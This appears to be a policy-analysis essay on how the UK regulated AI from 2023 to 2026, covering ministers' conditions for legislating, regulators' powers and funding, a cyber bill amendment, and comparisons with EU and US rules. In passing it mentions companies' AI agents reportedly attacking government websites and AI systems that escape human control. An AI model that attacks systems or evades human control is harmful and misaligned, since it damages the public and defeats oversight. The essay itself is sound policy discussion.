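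The government was also late in responding to its own consultation. Under the white paper's timetable, the response was due by the end of September 2023. In November Mian hoped for publication that year, and in December Donelan said it would come early in 2024. The response appeared on 6 February. Such delays are common in government, but these used up months of the last session before an election, and the committee's main complaint was that time was short.

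In the response, the UK government kept its non-statutory approach, which it said offered "critical adaptability". It also explained when it would consider a law for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. As quoted in the committee's final report, published by UK Parliament, ministers would want to have concluded that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate
- they had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks
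- they could not be confident enough that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks

These conditions were more informative than "when parliamentary time allows", but still vague. None included a number or a date, and ministers themselves would judge whether the conditions had been met. In May 2024 the committee asked for firmer criteria, perhaps based on models' performance or the computing power used to train them. It also wanted the next government to report to Parliament quarterly on whether the criteria had been met.

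Timing was also a problem. Donelan had argued in November that legislation was too slow for a technology whose next models were six months away. Under the February conditions, ministers would start to legislate only after losing confidence in the existing safeguards. By her own estimate, the law would then take another year, and developers could release more models in that time with only those safeguards in place.

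Business was pleased with the response. Computer Weekly quoted Benjamin Reid of the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' group, applauding ministers for "avoiding the temptation to rush to legislate".

The four conditions did not apply to the due-regard duty. But the government agreed to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits, as the committee had asked in August. Clark welcomed the decision in WiredGov's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*. By May, with an election approaching, the committee concluded that that Parliament no longer had time to fix any gaps the review might find.

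## What later events show about regulators' powers, UK law and foreign rules

### Regulators' powers and money

In February 2024, ministers promised a review of regulators' powers and remits. This was narrower than the gap analysis the committee had asked for, which would also have covered regulators' staff and money. Ministers separately announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI expertise and asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April.

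The government got some support from the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, which all told the committee they were well placed to deal with AI in their fields. This is some evidence that they had the powers they needed, because a regulator that lacks a power usually has good reason to ask for it. But digital markets are already a large part of these four regulators' work, so their confidence is weak evidence about the equality regulator or the inspectorate for employment agencies, on which the white paper's recruitment example also relied. Even Dame Melanie Dawes, who ran the communications regulator, Ofcom, wanted the government to have a team looking for gaps between regulators.

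Regulators were less confident about their funding. Dawes said the Treasury had held Ofcom to a flat cash budget for many years, and that Ofcom would need new resources if ministers wanted it to do more on AI. In July 2023, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises on ethics in public office, had asked regulators for an update for its *AI follow up report*. Many called AI a strategic priority, but some said tight budgets limited how quickly and widely they could respond.

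In its final report, published on 28 May 2024, the committee called the £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient". Split equally, it came to about £700,000 for each of the 14 regulators, or 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain. The comparison with Microsoft is not very useful, since a regulator does not need to match the turnover of the companies it oversees. A better argument is that £700,000 pays for only a handful of specialists for a year. The committee suggested a levy on industry, which has a precedent in the fees that already fund the financial regulator.

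The committee asked for less on legislation than it had in 2023. It now wanted the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if existing powers and voluntary commitments proved insufficient, and its recommendations on legislation did not repeat the call for a due-regard duty. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Clark said ministers should act quickly "if it turns out" that regulators lacked powers.

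The election partly explains this. Rishi Sunak had called it six days earlier, so there was no point in asking that Parliament for a bill. But Clark had already softened his position in February, when he said in a statement carried by WiredGov that it was right for the government to keep legislation "under review". In August 2023 the committee had wanted the duty regardless of the results of the gap analysis. By May 2024 it agreed with ministers that a law should wait for evidence that existing measures were failing, though it wanted ministers to say in advance what would count as failure.

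The committee also told the next government to publish the gap analysis, with proposals for joint investigations, referrals and information sharing. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the Labour government replied in January 2025 that existing regulators were in most cases best placed to oversee uses of AI. It promised them funding and help from a new Regulatory Innovation Office. The summary lists no commitment to publish the analysis. The new office's job was to help regulators update their rules and approve products faster, not to find out whether they could stop harmful ones.

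In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, examined the same system in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), drawing on ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated regulators' work on AI. It had heard of software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and of systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities. It also objected that developers could pass legal liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks.

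This is stronger evidence of gaps between regulators than of any one regulator lacking powers. A due-regard duty would not have fixed the problem with liability, and might have done little about coordination. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted to go much further, with a dedicated AI bill, bans on the most dangerous uses, and the single AI regulator that the white paper had rejected. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country had an approach that was fit for purpose.

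### From a duty on regulators to duties on developers

Labour called for binding rules on frontier developers in 2023, while in opposition, and promised them in its 2024 manifesto. Conservative ministers may also have been moving towards legislation. The committee's final report cites a *Financial Times* story from April 2024 that officials had begun drafting a law, which would probably limit the production of large language models. The same month, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the AI Safety Institute test a model before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley Park.

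The election stopped one piece of AI legislation. On 15 May 2024 MPs amended the Criminal Justice Bill to make it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, but the bill fell when Parliament dissolved two weeks later. A similar offence did not become law until 2025.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, Labour said it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but the speech listed no AI bill. The government replied to the committee on 10 January 2025, according to UK Parliament, more than seven months after the final report. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) describes ministers as agreeing with the committee that AI-specific legislation was required, but the committee had said only that the government should be ready to legislate.

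Labour also had a different law in mind. As quoted in Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, it would be "highly targeted" and put binding requirements on the "handful of companies" building the most powerful systems. Labour's bill would therefore have given new duties to OpenAI, whereas the 2023 proposal would only have required regulators to act, for example by making the equality regulator consider fairness when it dealt with recruitment software. For everyday uses of AI, Labour kept the Conservatives' reliance on existing regulators and their phrase "pro-innovation".

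Ministers also promised to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. But when the committee asked which developers had refused the institute access, ministers replied that many of the details were commercially sensitive.

In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government said the promised consultation would take place in spring 2025, but it did not happen that spring. In June the *Guardian* reported that ministers now wanted a more comprehensive bill that also covered copyright, and would leave it to a later parliamentary session. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill.

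Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, tried to create an AI authority through a private member's bill, which a backbencher introduces without government sponsorship. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed with that year's general election. Holmes reintroduced it in 2025, but it did not become law.

Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in summer 2026, promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Companies' AI agents had already reportedly attacked government websites in Australia, the US and Canada. Yet *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said this was an overstatement. Developers can train on material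 they own or have licensed, and those who use other people's work without permission mostly risk a civil lawsuit.

A few days later, on 12 October, Narayan sounded readier to act. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He told Parliament the same day that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He proposed using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, to deal with AI cyber attacks and with systems that escape human control.

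The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026) read it much more broadly in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On Smith's account, if an energy company used an AI model, ministers could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. They could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith complained that Parliament would have about one day to examine these powers.

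If Smith is right, the amendment resembles the enabling legislation that Clark suggested in 2023, except that it is aimed at developers and security. It also makes that method look bad, because ministers had three years to consult on powers over AI companies and then added them to a bill on another subject at one of its last stages.

Burnham still did not commit to an AI bill. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, that international principles should come first. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he hoped the G20 countries would agree by November 2027 on a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, incident reporting and independent testing. He conceded that the technology might force governments to act sooner, and that the cyber bill did not deal with the wider problems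 of AI. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government had stressed the role of existing regulators.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it regulated them and that no single country could pass such a law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) also reported his view that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. His position is hard to reconcile with the October amendment, at least as Smith reads it.

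Donelan objected in 2023 that a law might stifle innovation, while Reynolds worried that American companies would keep their products out of the UK. His worry is more concrete, but it applies only to laws that place duties on those companies. The committee's version of the bill would have avoided this objection because the due-regard duty placed no requirements on them. Labour exposed the bill to it by aiming the bill at developers.

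### How one market's rules spread

A large market's law can become a de facto standard in three steps. First, companies comply with the market's rules because it is too valuable to leave. Second, they sell the compliant version everywhere, because making a separate product for each country costs more than making one that meets the strictest rules. Third, these companies may ask other governments to adopt the same rules, so that their rivals bear the same costs. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" because the market has so often been the EU.

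The second step is the uncertain one for AI. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer will not train one for Europe and another for everyone else, so European rules about training data or safety tests should also affect models used elsewhere. But a company can easily release a model in one country and withhold it in another, or show a warning only to users in France, so rules about release and use may have no effect abroad.

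The due-regard duty contained no rule for companies, so only a stricter British law could have started this process. That law would have applied to a market of nearly 70 million people, compared with the EU's 450 million. Britain had more influence abroad through its summits and its testing institute. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which followed the one at Bletchley Park, 16 developers promised to identify and manage severe risks from their models and to be open about how they did so. California later put similar requirements into law. Britain needed no Act of Parliament to hold the summits, set up the institute or secure the promises, which is a point in the government's favour.

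The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also test them, manage serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the European Commission's code of practice on meeting these duties, while Meta refused.

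British customers use the same models, so they probably benefit from some of this work. This is the most plausible case of the EU's Act setting a standard in Britain, but it is hard to say how much the Act changed, because several of these companies had already promised at Bletchley Park and Seoul to run safety tests.

The EU has moved more slowly than the committee expected on everyday uses of AI. The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. If the white paper's fictional Good AI Recruitment Limited sold its product in France, it would have to keep records, check the quality of its data and provide for human oversight, and could face heavy fines for some breaches. But the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

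The delay to the EU's high-risk rules weakens the committee's warning. A British law passed in late 2025 would have been two years ahead of those rules, and even one passed in 2027 might still come first. The delay also gives some support to Donelan's fear of legislating too early, because the EU had to amend its Act before some of the main duties had begun to apply.

It also means there is little direct evidence yet of British firms choosing to follow the high-risk rules. A firm that sells in France must obey them there once they apply. They would be a de facto standard only if the firm also used the same checks for customers in Britain, where the law would not require them. Other countries' laws are not conclusive evidence of EU influence either. South Korea passed an AI Act in December 2024 with extra duties for "high-impact" uses, which look much like the EU's high-risk ones, but its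 fines are far smaller, and the resemblance does not prove that one law led to the other.

American rules proved less durable than the committee had assumed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained 26 requirements. The committee criticised the order in its final report for binding only federal bodies, although it noted in the same chapter that developers of the most powerful models had to report on their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can issue or revoke an executive order quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress. British ministers who preferred voluntary agreements to a statute ran a similar risk.

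Congress had passed no general AI law by the end of 2025, and US states did much of the legislating instead. By 11 January 2024, legislators in 20 states had filed or introduced 89 new bills that mentioned AI. In September 2025 California required frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and New York passed a comparable law that December. Colorado had passed a broader Act on high-risk uses in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect, much as the EU did. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state laws he considered too burdensome. A British company looking for an American standard to follow would have found several, some of which the federal government opposed.

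By late 2026 the British government was more worried about access to American models than about American rules. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had been negotiating with the developers and the US government so that the renamed AI Security Institute could keep testing models before release. The institute was then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the voluntary system was working better than it had in 2024. But according to Constantin, officials feared that even creating a new regulator could lead to the institute losing its early access.

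Based on some figures, regulation on the EU's scale appears to have a real but limited effect on access. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the US. Smith blamed regulatory friction. But Britain had no AI Act, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection law or a commercial decision to launch in America first. If the EU's Act explained the whole difference between the EU and Britain, it would account for four releases in every hundred.

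Companies might be less patient with Britain, because they would lose fewer customers by leaving. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament has the legal power to do so, but companies will accept those terms only if their British sales are worth the trouble.
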